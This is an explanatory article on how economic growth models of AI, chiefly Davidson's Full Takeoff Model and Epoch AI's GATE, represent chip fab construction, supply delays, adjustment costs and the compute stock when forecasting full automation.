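# Chip factories and their delays in economic models of AI growth

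## How a growth model can produce its own computing power

An economic growth model is a set of equations that links an economy's output to its labour, capital and technology over time. Researchers have adapted such models to artificial intelligence, mainly to estimate when AI could reach full automation and how fast the economy would grow on the way. Full automation is the point at which AI can perform every task the model counts, which may be only cognitive tasks or all labour, depending on the modeller. Most of these models treat computing power as an input to AI progress, because AI systems have improved largely by using more of it. A modeller can take the future supply of computing power from an outside forecast or make it endogenous, meaning that the model's other variables determine it. In the endogenous case, the modelled economy spends part of its income on chips, which add to its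 computing power.

A growth model with endogenous computing power, meaning that the modelled economy buys its own, needs assumptions about how quickly chip production can grow and how much it costs to speed up that growth. AI chips come from fabs, factories that make chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, and a leading-edge fab costs billions of dollars and takes years to build. Slow growth in chip production delays full automation in the model, by an amount that depends on what else is driving AI forward in the meantime.

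### Output that pays for chips

AI does work that raises output, some of the gain is spent on more chips, and the extra chips let AI do more work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw this loop as a chain of arrows. Each arrow carries an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. Suppose 1% more AI capability yields 0.5% more output, investment in computing power rises in proportion to output, and 1% more computing power for training yields 0.4% more capability. The product is 0.5 × 1 × 0.4, or 0.2. A loop's strength has to exceed 1 for it to accelerate without outside help, so this one would die out on its own. It can still bring the total above 1 when added to other loops, such as the one in which AI improves its own software.

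Output in this scheme can be a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI company. Cunningham and colleagues think the company version is plainly under way, with better models bringing in revenue that buys chips. One company can get its chips by outbidding another, but the industry as a whole can get more chips only if manufacturers make more.

The condition for acceleration determines whether growth would speed up, but not whether one turn of the loop takes a month or a decade. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect these loops to be slower. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) does include the loop from output to research funding. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity,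 in which growth runs to infinity in finite time. Building a fab takes roughly a third of those six years, so the length of a turn is important.

The money can buy more chips of existing designs, which eventually requires more fabs. It can also pay for research that raises hardware price-performance, the computing power obtained per dollar of hardware, or for software research, which cuts the computation needed for a given result. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, tracks these three uses separately. Its starting point for hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. Software efficiency is the number of "effective" operations that each real one is worth. Multiplying raw computing power by software efficiency gives effective compute, which determines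 which tasks AI can do.

### Fixed trends and derived ones

The best-known forecast of the older kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Bio Anchors). Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and its evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, then worked out when a single project could afford that much. The affordability estimate took three trends as given, which Epoch AI summarised as follows. The price of computation halves about every two and a half years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The efficiency of algorithms doubles every two to three years.

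Together, the spending and price trends make the largest training run grow by a factor of about 1.9 a year. This projected growth is the same whether AI has by then transformed the economy or earned nothing, and whether or not anyone has built the fabs. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) kept the basic design but replaced the trends with a model in which spending on research drives progress in both hardware and software. Spending rises as AI becomes more useful, and AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. In simulations, this automation shortened the transition from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them by a factor of about two and a half. Davidson also listed reasons the transition might be slow, including that the supply chain for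 AI chips is too complex to scale up easily.

Fixed trends have predicted chips fairly well so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts with later data from Epoch AI. Both forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation but badly wrong on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Up to the middle of the decade, then, it made little difference to hardware forecasts whether a modeller assumed a trend or derived one. This is a weak test of the derived version, though, because the feedback loop had barely started, and for most of those years AI earned far too little to pay for its own chips.

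The retrospective also reports that John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model and got human-level AI in 2030. Very few fabs not yet started could contribute much before then.

### From wafer to data centre

*How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Once the chip is designed, a fab builds the circuits on a wafer, layer by layer, and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Packaging joins the processor dies to stacks of fast memory. The package then goes onto a board, which goes into a server in a data centre rack.

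Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the main components of an AI chip separately because different production lines make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, processes the wafers for the processor dies on its most advanced lines. Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor, in their own fabs. TSMC joins the two with a packaging process called CoWoS.

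Some delays arise only when a company adds capacity. It needs permits, a building with extremely clean air, and tools, above all the lithography machines that print circuit patterns. *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026), from the trade outlet eWeek, lists these among the constraints on AI chips. The new fab then goes through a ramp, the period in which it raises its output and its share of working chips to the planned level. The paper on *GATE* gives 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, which can be compared with records of 635 fab projects and of TSMC's plant in Arizona.

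Other delays affect every chip, even one from a fab that has run for years. Processing a wafer takes months, and the dies then wait for packaging and memory. Epoch AI has to correct for these manufacturing lags when it works back from finished chips to the wafers used to make them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also notes that delivered chips can take more time to install and bring online. Finished chips can't be used until the data centre has power and cooling.

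The delay that matters most depends on where the shortage is. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. On those figures, they could have obtained about eight times as many wafers without any new logic fabs, by outbidding phone and PC makers. Memory had no such reserve, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, a Korean memory maker, and for the lithography machines.

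According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. At the more recent rate, AI's use of logic wafers would grow eightfold and exhaust the reserve in a little over two years if each wafer yielded the same computing power, or somewhat later with better chips. A model that uses one average delay for chip supply will therefore tend to be too pessimistic while AI can still take wafers from other products, and too optimistic after that.

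### The stock lags behind the flow

Fabs produce a flow of chips, so many a month. AI runs on the compute stock, all the AI hardware in use at a given time. *GATE* connects them with an equation that economists also use for machines and buildings:

change in Q = I × H − δ × Q

Here Q is the compute stock in operations per year, I is spending on new hardware (after subtracting any extra cost of expanding quickly), H is the number of operations per year that a dollar buys, and δ is the share of the stock that is lost each year. Epoch AI set δ at about 30%.

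A stock of 100 units of computing power that loses 30% a year stays at 100 if fabs produce 30 units a year. The table shows the stock at the end of each year if production doubles at once and if the doubling has to wait two years for a new fab. The last row shows effective compute if programmers double the efficiency of the software instead.

| End of year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
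| Chip production doubles at once | 130 | 151 | 166 | 176 | 183 |
| Chip production doubles after a two-year wait | 100 | 100 | 130 | 151 | 166 |
| Software efficiency doubles at once | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Even with no wait, doubling production raises computing power by only 30% after a year, and the stock takes about two years to get halfway to its new level of 200. With the wait, computing power is two thirds higher after five years.

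The first row also describes a better chip. If engineers double the operations per chip and the fabs go on making the same number, the flow doubles from 30 to 60 and the stock creeps up exactly as before, because the old chips in the racks have not improved. Software is different: a better program can run on every chip already installed. In *GATE* the asymmetry is visible in the equation for effective compute, C, where S is software efficiency:

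change in C = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + I × H × S

Software growth multiplies the whole of C, whereas H applies only to new spending. So a model in which AI speeds up both software and hardware research will show software gains first, and a long hardware lag widens the gap. The equation slightly overstates how quickly software gains arrive, because an improvement in training methods raises the abilities of AI only after someone has trained a new system with it, which can take months.

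Actual growth has been much faster than in the table, which shortens the lag. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, with 2.7 times as much installed as in 2024. Ignoring retirements, two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 had been installed that year, and about nine tenths within two years. In a stock that young, a better chip design spreads quickly. If production levelled off, the stock would keep growing for a few years, and each new design would take longer to spread.

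Fast growth also hides the effect of a doubtful assumption. The 30% in *GATE* covers obsolescence as well as breakdowns, but an obsolete chip still performs its operations until its owner switches it off. Epoch AI does not explicitly adjust its sales data for retirements, reasoning that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service and make up little of the total anyway. While the stock triples every year, losing 30% of last year's chips reduces this year's stock by only about a tenth. The rate matters much more under constant production, where the stock settles at a little over three years' output if 30% drops out annually and at ten years' output if 10% does.

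### A cap, a price or a wait

Modellers have represented slow chip supply in three main ways. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model caps how fast chip output can grow, *GATE* makes expansion more expensive the faster it goes, and a later forecast by Epoch AI includes an explicit waiting time.

With a cap of, say, 50% a year, it takes four years to get all the extra chips. The first ones arrive in the first year, and spending more can't make the rest arrive sooner.

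If a model includes an adjustment cost that rises with the speed of construction, the economy can get chip factories sooner by paying more. If the extra cost per year rises with the square of the speed, halving the construction time doubles the total extra cost, because the economy pays four times as much per year for half as many years. A country that AI has made very rich might be willing to pay that.

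With a waiting time of three years, an order for fabs is filled all at once, three years after it is placed. Foresight then matters more than money. A planner who knew in 2026 how many chips the world would want in 2029 could order the fabs in 2026, and the wait would cause no shortage. Companies that doubt the forecast will order late or order too little, so adding a waiting time to a model but giving investors perfect foresight removes much of the wait's effect.

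The choice also affects whether growth can explode, meaning reach infinity in finite time. Under a cap, chip output grows exponentially at best. Under a fixed wait, this year's new chips depend on orders placed three years ago by an economy of finite size, so the loop through the fabs cannot cause an explosion, however strong it is. The software loop still can, if it is strong enough without new chips. A rising price does not by itself prevent an explosion, because a rich enough economy can keep paying for faster expansion.

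Real chip supply has some features of each. Customers are offering to pay for SK Hynix's production lines to speed up supply, but the shortage is still expected to last through 2027. A cap on fab growth can't be read directly from the 2.5-fold annual growth in AI chips' computing power, because that figure also reflects better designs and wafers that would once have gone into phones. Fab output can grow far more slowly for years before the difference shows up in that figure.

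## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: a cap on how fast chip output can grow

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model was the first detailed attempt to calculate the supply of AI chips within a model of AI progress instead of extrapolating it. Davidson built it at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI wrote the code and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the model. The model caps growth in chip output, initially at 22% a year. A developer can soften the cap's effect by putting more of the existing chips into one training run, and faster economic growth raises the cap itself.

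### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson mainly asks how many years would pass between AI that could readily take over a fifth of cognitive tasks and AI that could take over all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the switch within a year.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gives a median estimate of 10³⁶ FLOP for training AI that can do every task, using 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used a few times 10²⁴ FLOP. AI that can do 20% of the tasks would need 10³² FLOP. Davidson calls the difference between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2,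 and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two orders of magnitude.

The model crosses the gap by enlarging the biggest training run:

effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × worldwide spending on computing × share of it in the largest run

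The growth rates of the four factors add up. Fabs come in through worldwide spending.

Davidson expects investment to jump once governments, armies and large technology companies grasp what AI could earn, which he calls the "wake up". AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI was in the tens of billions when he wrote. In the model, the wake-up comes when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year. Human and capital inputs to hardware research then grow at 17% a year instead of about 4%, labour in software research grows at 25% instead of 20%, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run rises quickly. Davidson calls these "hacky assumptions" because no firm in the model weighs the cost of an investment against its profit. The model also simplifies by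 having the wake-up happen on a single date. The offers to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines look like what he expected after the wake-up, but investors seem to be waking up gradually.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each calculates output from capital, labour and effective compute. AI does a larger share of the tasks in each area as training runs grow, but some tasks always need machines and equipment. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI labour with no extra capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

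In a simple version of the model without automation, crossing the gap takes eight years. In the full model, it takes twelve years without automation, because that model includes more bottlenecks, and five years with automation. Epoch AI also ran the full model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The median time to cross the gap was three years, and the median date for full automation was 2043.

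*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years, presumably from a different version, and Coefficient Giving now warns that some of the summary may be outdated. Software improved much faster than Davidson expected, and John Crox's rerun with newer growth rates moved the date for human-level AI to 2030. The date also depends heavily on the training requirement. With a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, Davidson's own median date was already 2033.

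### Where the 22% comes from

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the summary, looks for comparable cases to estimate how fast the world could expand chip production if it were trying about as hard as it could. The growth rates are instantaneous (continuously compounded), so 22% comes to about 25% over a full year. Dividing 0.693 by the rate gives the doubling time in years.

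| Evidence | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years | Range Davidson drew from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6–18% | 3.9–11.6 | 5–20%, left out of the average |
| TSMC revenue | 14–29% | 2.4–5.0 | 15–30% |
| Wartime munitions output | 20–45% | 1.5–3.5 | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab | 14–35% | 2–5 | 10–25% |

Semiconductor revenue grew 6% a year from 2012 to 2020 and 18% a year from 2018 to 2020. Demand limited that growth, so it's a poor guide to how fast output could grow if buyers wanted every chip the industry could make. The faster growth after 2018 may show how fast the industry can expand under pressure, or it may reflect a temporary surge in demand that supply didn't match. Davidson found this line of evidence the least informative.

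TSMC is a better comparison because one company can outgrow its market by taking customers from rivals. Its revenue grew 14% a year from 2011 to 2021 and 29% a year from 2019 to 2021. Its capital spending was growing even faster, at 35%, which suggested to Davidson that TSMC was expanding and not just charging more. But its workforce had grown only 8% a year, and he doubted that output could grow at 30% for long without faster hiring. TSMC can also poach engineers from its competitors, which the industry as a whole can't do.

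Davidson cut the top of the range for munitions from 45% to 30% because wartime governments had refitted existing factories, and nobody can refit an ordinary factory to make leading-edge chips.

Davidson got the build times of two to five years from what he calls a quick Google search. He assumed the number of fabs could double in that time, but thought this was aggressive, so he lowered the growth rates. He also looked at growth in the AI chip market, then about 30%, but didn't use it because AI chips were probably displacing other chips on existing production lines.

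The midpoints of the last three ranges are 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average just under 22%. At that rate, chip output would double about every three years and two months. Dropping any one of the three ranges moves the average only to between 20% and 24%, partly because of Davidson's adjustments to the ranges. The midpoints of the unadjusted ranges average 26%, so his downward adjustments add about six months to the doubling time.

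Davidson would be surprised by a figure below 10%, which seems very low if people are doing their best to make more chips. He would also be surprised by one above 40%, because output would then double in less than 21 months even though the process is complex and needs workers with rare skills. This range is wide: over ten years, growth of 10% multiplies chip output by 2.7, growth of 22% by 9 and growth of 40% by 55. He describes his investment figures as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". His list of open questions begins with how long it would take to double annual chip production if people were willing to spend trillions of dollars on it, and he suggests asking someone at TSMC, Intel or Samsung.

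### Build time and doubling time

Davidson reasons that if a fab takes three years to build, the number of fabs could double every three years, because each existing fab could lend its expertise to the construction of another one while people train to work there. The doubling follows only if every fab in the world is always helping to build one more, which would require as many fabs under construction as in operation at all times.

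The same check works for any growth rate. All the capacity that will open within one build time must already be under construction. If capacity grows at rate g and a fab takes T years to build, the capacity under construction is e^(gT) − 1 times the capacity in operation. The table assumes that no fab closes and that new ones reach full output as soon as they open.

| Growth in capacity | 2 years to build | 3 years to build | 5 years to build |
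|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 13% | 20% | 35% |
| 22% | 55% | 93% | 200% |
| 40% | 123% | 232% | 639% |

With a build time of three years, going from 6% growth to 22% means having almost five times as much capacity under construction. Whether that is possible depends on cleanroom builders, toolmakers and skilled staff. The build time determines when the first extra chips arrive, but how many arrive depends on the number of fabs started. A rich enough world might start two fabs for every one it has, which would triple capacity in three years. If tools were available for only one new fab per four existing ones, capacity would grow at about 7% a year with the same build time. So the fab line in Davidson's table is weak evidence for any particular growth rate. Companies can also get more chips out of the fabs they have, which neither calculation includes.

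Equating the two times also leaves out a delay. In the model, chip output starts to grow at 22% a year as soon as the world wakes up, although any fab that opens in the next two or three years must have been started before then. Suppose output had been growing at 6% a year and a fab takes three years to build. Three years after the wake-up, output would be up by 20%, compared with 93% if it had grown at 22% from the first day. Part of this delay would be over before AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, because the wake-up comes when AI can do 6% of them.

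### Dollars that stand for chips

Davidson treats worldwide spending on computing as the number of chips and FLOP per dollar as the performance of each chip, ignoring any rise in the price of a chip of given quality. He does this because he expects production, rather than willingness to pay, to limit the supply of computing power after the wake-up.

If buyers doubled their chip budgets within a year while fabs made only 25% more chips, the average price would rise by 60%, but the model would record only a 25% increase in spending. This has little effect on the predicted date of full automation, since a training run needs the same chips whatever their price. But part of the evidence for the 22% is revenue, which also rises when a company charges more or sells better chips. The model counts better chips separately, under FLOP per dollar, so it may count some of the same progress twice. The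 simplification also ignores that high prices make new fabs more profitable, which is the main way a shortage speeds up construction.

Chip spending stops growing when it reaches 10% of world output, which was about $10 trillion a year when Davidson wrote. He starts from the 60% or so of GDP that goes to wages, because he expects AI to come to play a similar role to human brains. He then lowers the figure because running AI has other costs and AI may earn less than people do now. Some passages of the *Takeoff speeds report* still use an earlier figure of 30%. Neither ceiling matters much, because the model usually reaches full automation first. Even if all of the semiconductor industry's $550 billion in revenue counted as AI computing, spending would take 13 years to reach $10 trillion at 22% growth. If prices rose in real terms, spending could reach the ceiling sooner.

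### How automation raises the cap

The 22% applies while the world economy grows at its usual 3% or so. Any economic growth above 3% is added to the 22%, so if AI raises economic growth to 5%, chip output grows at 24%. In the model, AI has no special role in building or running fabs, although it has one in hardware and software research. Davidson calls this conservative, because demand for computing would probably draw AI labour into chip manufacturing first.

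That is fair for the early years, but the rule becomes very generous close to full automation. The summary gives median doubling times for world output of 8.4 years at five years before full automation, 2.4 years at two years before and 0.7 years at one year before. Converted to growth rates and added to the 22%, these imply that chip output grows at about 27%, 48% and 118% a year. The last figure is a doubling every seven months, while every fab in Davidson's sources took at least two years to build. It is also far above his own limit of 40%, though he set that limit with human effort in mind. Davidson thinks the model's economic growth is too fast because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI.

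Because the model's cap on chip growth rises with the economy, it doesn't prevent explosive growth in the feedback loop through the fabs, which a fixed cap would prevent. In practice, the excess growth comes too late to move the date of full automation by much, because chips made in the last few months before that date have little time to contribute.

### Diverting chips to one training run

The largest training run can grow much faster than chip output because a developer can use a larger share of existing chips, which requires no new fabs. Drew Lohn, a researcher at the think tank CSET, estimated for Davidson that the world's stand-alone graphics processors could perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year of non-stop use. Davidson thinks one training run could realistically use up to 10% of a year's computation, for example by using 30% of the chips for four months. A run that size would be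 about a thousand times as large as the largest run of mid-2022.

Davidson expected most of this reserve to be gone before AI became very capable. He roughly estimated that by 2030, spending on the largest training run would have grown 400-fold and spending on graphics processors only fivefold, leaving room for another 10- to 100-fold increase.

Davidson's documents give different rates for how fast the share would rise after the wake-up. The summary describes the share as tripling every year but gives a growth rate of 72%, which is only about a doubling when compounded continuously. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives both 110%, which is a tripling, and 75%. At these rates the share takes two or three years to grow tenfold, while chip output growing at 22% takes more than ten. In the simple version of the model, effective compute in the largest run initially grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude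 a year. Diversion accounts for about half of that growth and new chip production for about a seventh.

The fastest takeoffs depend on diverting existing chip production to the largest training run. Davidson imagines one buyer making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and using it for a training run a hundred times larger than any before. According to Davidson's summary, takeoffs of less than a year happen mostly when the effective FLOP gap is small and there is plenty of room for diversion. Diversion works only once, because after the largest run's share of chips reaches its maximum, the run can grow no faster than the number of chips, their performance and the software allow. In the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, spending on the largest runs roughly tripled each year over the past decade but only doubles each year while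 AI crosses the gap, and the number of AI chips in the world is one possible limit.

Chipmakers can also divert wafers from phones and PCs to AI, which is different from moving finished chips into one training run. The model handles this awkwardly. Its median estimate counts only stand-alone graphics processors. Before the wake-up, Davidson lets these take a growing share of fab output, so spending on them could rise fivefold by 2030, or roughly 20% a year. After the wake-up he uses 22%, a figure for how fast total chip production could expand, so in the model a worldwide rush to buy AI chips barely speeds up their production.

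In the model, 22% more chips each year and a doubling of FLOP per dollar every three years together raise the computing capacity added each year by 57%. Recent growth has been much faster, at about 150% a year since 2024 according to Epoch AI. Fabs could support this without growing as fast themselves because AI chips took such a small share of their advanced wafers. The model's 22% growth rate was far too low for AI chips in these years but may still be about right for the fabs.

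### A year from design to production

In the model, each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. Davidson includes a "hardware adoption delay" between the design of a new chip and its arrival on the market. His best guess is one year. In the slow case the delay is two and a half years, roughly the time needed to build a new fab. In the fast case there is no delay, because existing production lines can make the new design almost at once.

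The one-year delay is an average over improvements that need a new fab and improvements that don't. If the slow and fast cases were the only possibilities, a one-year average would mean that 40% of improvements needed a new fab. After the delay, making enough of the new chips to matter still takes months or years, which the model tracks separately through the stock of chips in use.

Using an average delay is a problem when takeoff lasts about three years. A new circuit layout could be in production within months, while a new manufacturing process discovered at the start of takeoff would reach the market when takeoff was nearly over. The model applies a one-year delay to both, so easy improvements arrive too late and hard ones too early. The net effect depends on how much designers can still gain on existing processes, which Davidson lists among his open questions.

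One reader objected that very rapid hardware progress would require new factories for the companies that make chipmaking machines, as well as new fabs, and that the delay could be much longer than Davidson's one-year estimate. Davidson agreed, adding that the estimate was an average, and accepted that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware. If a toolmaker needed two years to expand and the fab then took two and a half, the total delay would be four and a half years, longer than his median takeoff. The objection also applies to the 22% figure, because the supply of tools limits how many fabs can be equipped at once.

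## Epoch AI's GATE model: a rising price for expanding quickly

Epoch AI released GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, in March 2025. Instead of Davidson's cap, it uses an adjustment cost on computing hardware, and a single decision-maker with foresight chooses how fast to expand. Both features are common in economics, but together they let money substitute for construction time and lead to a level of spending that Epoch AI considers unrealistic.

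### One planner and five uses for output

Economists call such a decision-maker a social planner. Every year the planner divides world output, initially $110 trillion, among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also splits computing power between training new AI and running existing AI. The planner aims to give a typical household the best possible stream of consumption, counting the benefits of each year about 5% less than those of the year before.

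GATE's planner takes AI's potential into account from the beginning, whereas the world in Davidson's model recognizes it only on a particular date. The planner knows how much computing power it will take to automate each task and how much output will follow, and weighs that gain against the consumption given up to pay for it. Epoch AI chose this approach partly to avoid making assumptions about how AI companies compete. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, pointed out that sufficiently complete markets would reach the same result if research had no spillovers, meaning benefits to people who didn't pay for it.

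Full automation in GATE means AI can do every economically useful task, including physical work. The model leaves out robots, so enough computing power can automate a building site. By default, full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ effective FLOP, a figure Epoch AI based on Cotra's Bio Anchors. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start, when the largest training run is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The share starts to rise at roughly 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP. Running AI longer on each task can make up for a training shortfall of up to two and a half orders of magnitude.

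Each automated task gets "digital workers", whose number depends on how much computing power the planner assigns to that task. Tasks that still need people limit total output, but they limit it less as more people move into them.

### What speed costs

In GATE, the compute stock Q gains I × H a year and loses 30%. I is what the new hardware would cost with no premium for speed, and H starts at 10¹⁸ operations a year per dollar. Epoch AI based the 30% on Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics processors ran for an average of about 2.8 years before failing. That average implies a rate nearer 36%, although replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer.

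The planner has to pay more than I. The full bill is

total spending = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ (the Greek letter chi) sets how steeply costs rise with speed, and its default is 4. The timescale a, by default two years, sets how slowly the economy has to expand to avoid a large premium. The product I × H is the computing power added per year, so dividing it by Q gives yearly additions as a share of the stock. If x stands for that share, the average price of new hardware, as a multiple of the ordinary price, is

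((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8x, which equals 1 + 3x + 4x² + 2x³

The last unit bought costs (1 + 2x)³ times the ordinary price. This is more than the average unit costs, because each additional unit makes the expansion faster and so raises the price. The table compares these multiples with the ones GATE uses for ordinary capital.

| Yearly additions as a share of the stock | Growth rate of the compute stock after losses | Average price of computing hardware | Price of the last unit | Average price of ordinary capital |
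|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −20% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 25% | −5% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.13 |
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 20% | 3.75 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 10 | 27 | 1.5 |
| 200% | 170% | 39 | 125 | 2 |

Ordinary capital has an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, which reduces the formula to a multiple of 1 + x/2. It also wears out more slowly than computing hardware, at 6.5% a year. Replacing what wears out therefore costs only 3% more than the ordinary price, compared with 2.3 times the ordinary price for computing hardware.

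The premium in GATE depends on how large chip production is relative to the stock of chips, not on how fast production is growing. The model tracks the stock of chips but not fabs, so the planner pays the premium again every year. Real fabs keep producing for many years after their owners have paid for them, and those that made enough chips last year to replace 30% of the stock can do so again this year without any construction. A formula that made it expensive to raise chip output from one year to the next would describe the industry better.

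The premium also applies when chips improve. Suppose additions are running at 50% of the stock a year and designers suddenly double the operations per dollar. The fabs make the same number of chips as before, but those chips now add 100% of the stock each year. The average multiple rises from 3.75 to 10, so the planner pays 2.7 times as much for the same number of chips, even though no fabs have been added. The premium shrinks again as the stock grows. Until then, GATE overstates the cost of benefiting from a sudden improvement in design, which is one of the few ways to get more computing power without a new fab.

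Epoch AI's example of adjustment costs seems to swap the share of investment that is lost with the share that becomes hardware. In the example, an economy with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year invests 100% of the value of its stock in a year, and Epoch AI puts the loss to adjustment costs at around 70%. Under the formula, x + x²/2 must equal 1, where x is new hardware as a fraction of the existing stock. That makes x about 0.73, so about 73% of the money becomes new hardware and 27% is lost. The 70% figure is roughly right for the default computing hardware settings, under which 37% becomes hardware and 63% is lost.

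### From a construction time to a price

The two-year timescale comes from the paper's figure of 1.6 to 2.2 years for building a fab. Epoch AI concluded that the industry can expand substantially in just under two years without extreme costs. Users of the online version can set the timescale between one and four years.

The exponent is not based on such data. Epoch AI used the standard value of 2 for ordinary capital. It wanted something "substantially steeper" for AI chips because their supply chain depends on advanced tools and materials that are hard to scale up, so it chose 4 and allowed a range of 3 to 5. Golub called the paper's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a better explanation of its formulas, especially the one for capital. He added that modellers have to start somewhere, and that a written formula at least gives people something to argue about.

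Chip costs vary widely across the permitted range. At the mild end (exponent 3, timescale one year), replacing worn-out chips costs 1.3 times the ordinary price, and adding 100% of the stock in a year costs 2.3 times. At the steep end (exponent 5, timescale four years), these multiples rise to 8.4 and 156.

It's also doubtful that a construction time can serve as the timescale. According to Epoch AI, 1 divided by the timescale is the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant, which would be 50% a year for a timescale of two years. But at that rate the average price has already nearly quadrupled, and the last unit costs eight times the ordinary price. A price stays within 10% of the ordinary price only if annual additions are below about 3% of the stock, a tenth of the rate needed to replace losses.

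Recent growth provides a rough check on the formula. Tripling the stock in a year, as the world did in 2025, means adding to it at a continuous rate of about 110% of the current stock per year, even if nothing is retired. At that pace, the formula gives an average price about 12 times the ordinary one. But the ordinary price in GATE is what buyers paid for an H100 when the industry was already multiplying its output of AI computing power every year. That price therefore already included any extra cost of expanding quickly, and the formula adds this cost a second time.

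So GATE was too pessimistic about the cost of expansion in these years, partly because chips improved and AI could draw on a reserve of wafers from phones and PCs. Once AI has used up that reserve, the actual cost of expanding quickly will rise, but we can't tell from this whether it will rise to anything like 12 times the ordinary price.

### Money instead of time

The formula makes very fast expansion too easy, because spending more always speeds it up. Doubling the compute stock in three months would raise the average price to about 106 times the ordinary one. In the model, a sufficiently rich world could pay that and get the chips on time, however long a fab takes to build.

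As a result, spending in GATE is never too late to help. Suppose that it takes two years to build a fab and that full automation is 18 months away. A fab started now would open too late to help, whatever its owner pays. In GATE, hardware bought in those last 18 months still helps, and by then automation has made the economy rich enough to buy a lot of it. Improvements in chip design also take effect without a delay, unlike in Davidson's model.

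Because the exponent is steep, doubling the speed of expansion costs almost 16 times as much when the speed is already high, so a large increase in the budget buys only a modest increase in hardware. For an economy of a given size, this works much like a cap on how fast hardware can grow. But the cap rises as output grows, and its level depends on an exponent that Epoch AI chose by judgement. The cap also limits growth without delaying its start.

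In GATE the premium is also a real loss, because it goes on wasted effort, such as overtime or hurried construction, and nobody can consume or invest it afterwards. In an actual shortage, much of a high chip price is profit for Nvidia, TSMC or a memory maker, which can spend it on something else, including new fabs. A planner for the whole world would count only the wasted part as a cost. So market prices during a shortage are a poor guide to the right exponent, even if someone collected enough of them to estimate it.

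Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the paper, worried that GATE's projections might be too slow. He thought it did better than earlier models at representing how AI's earnings pay for more fabs. But he couldn't tell whether AI in the model could change how fast fabs can be built, either by automating the work or, if it became far more capable than people, by bypassing the existing supply chain with something like nanotechnology. He called the assumptions on this and similar questions "fatal" because he thought they amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than humans.

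The equations support his point about the fabs. The exponent and the timescale stay fixed throughout a simulation, so AI makes expansion more affordable but never makes a given rate of expansion easier. This problem is separate from the missing delay and pushes the date of full automation in the opposite direction. In a model with an explicit wait, AI that could cut construction time from two years to one would matter a lot. GATE can represent that speedup only if a user lowers the timescale for the whole simulation, including the years before such AI exists.

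### The heat limit

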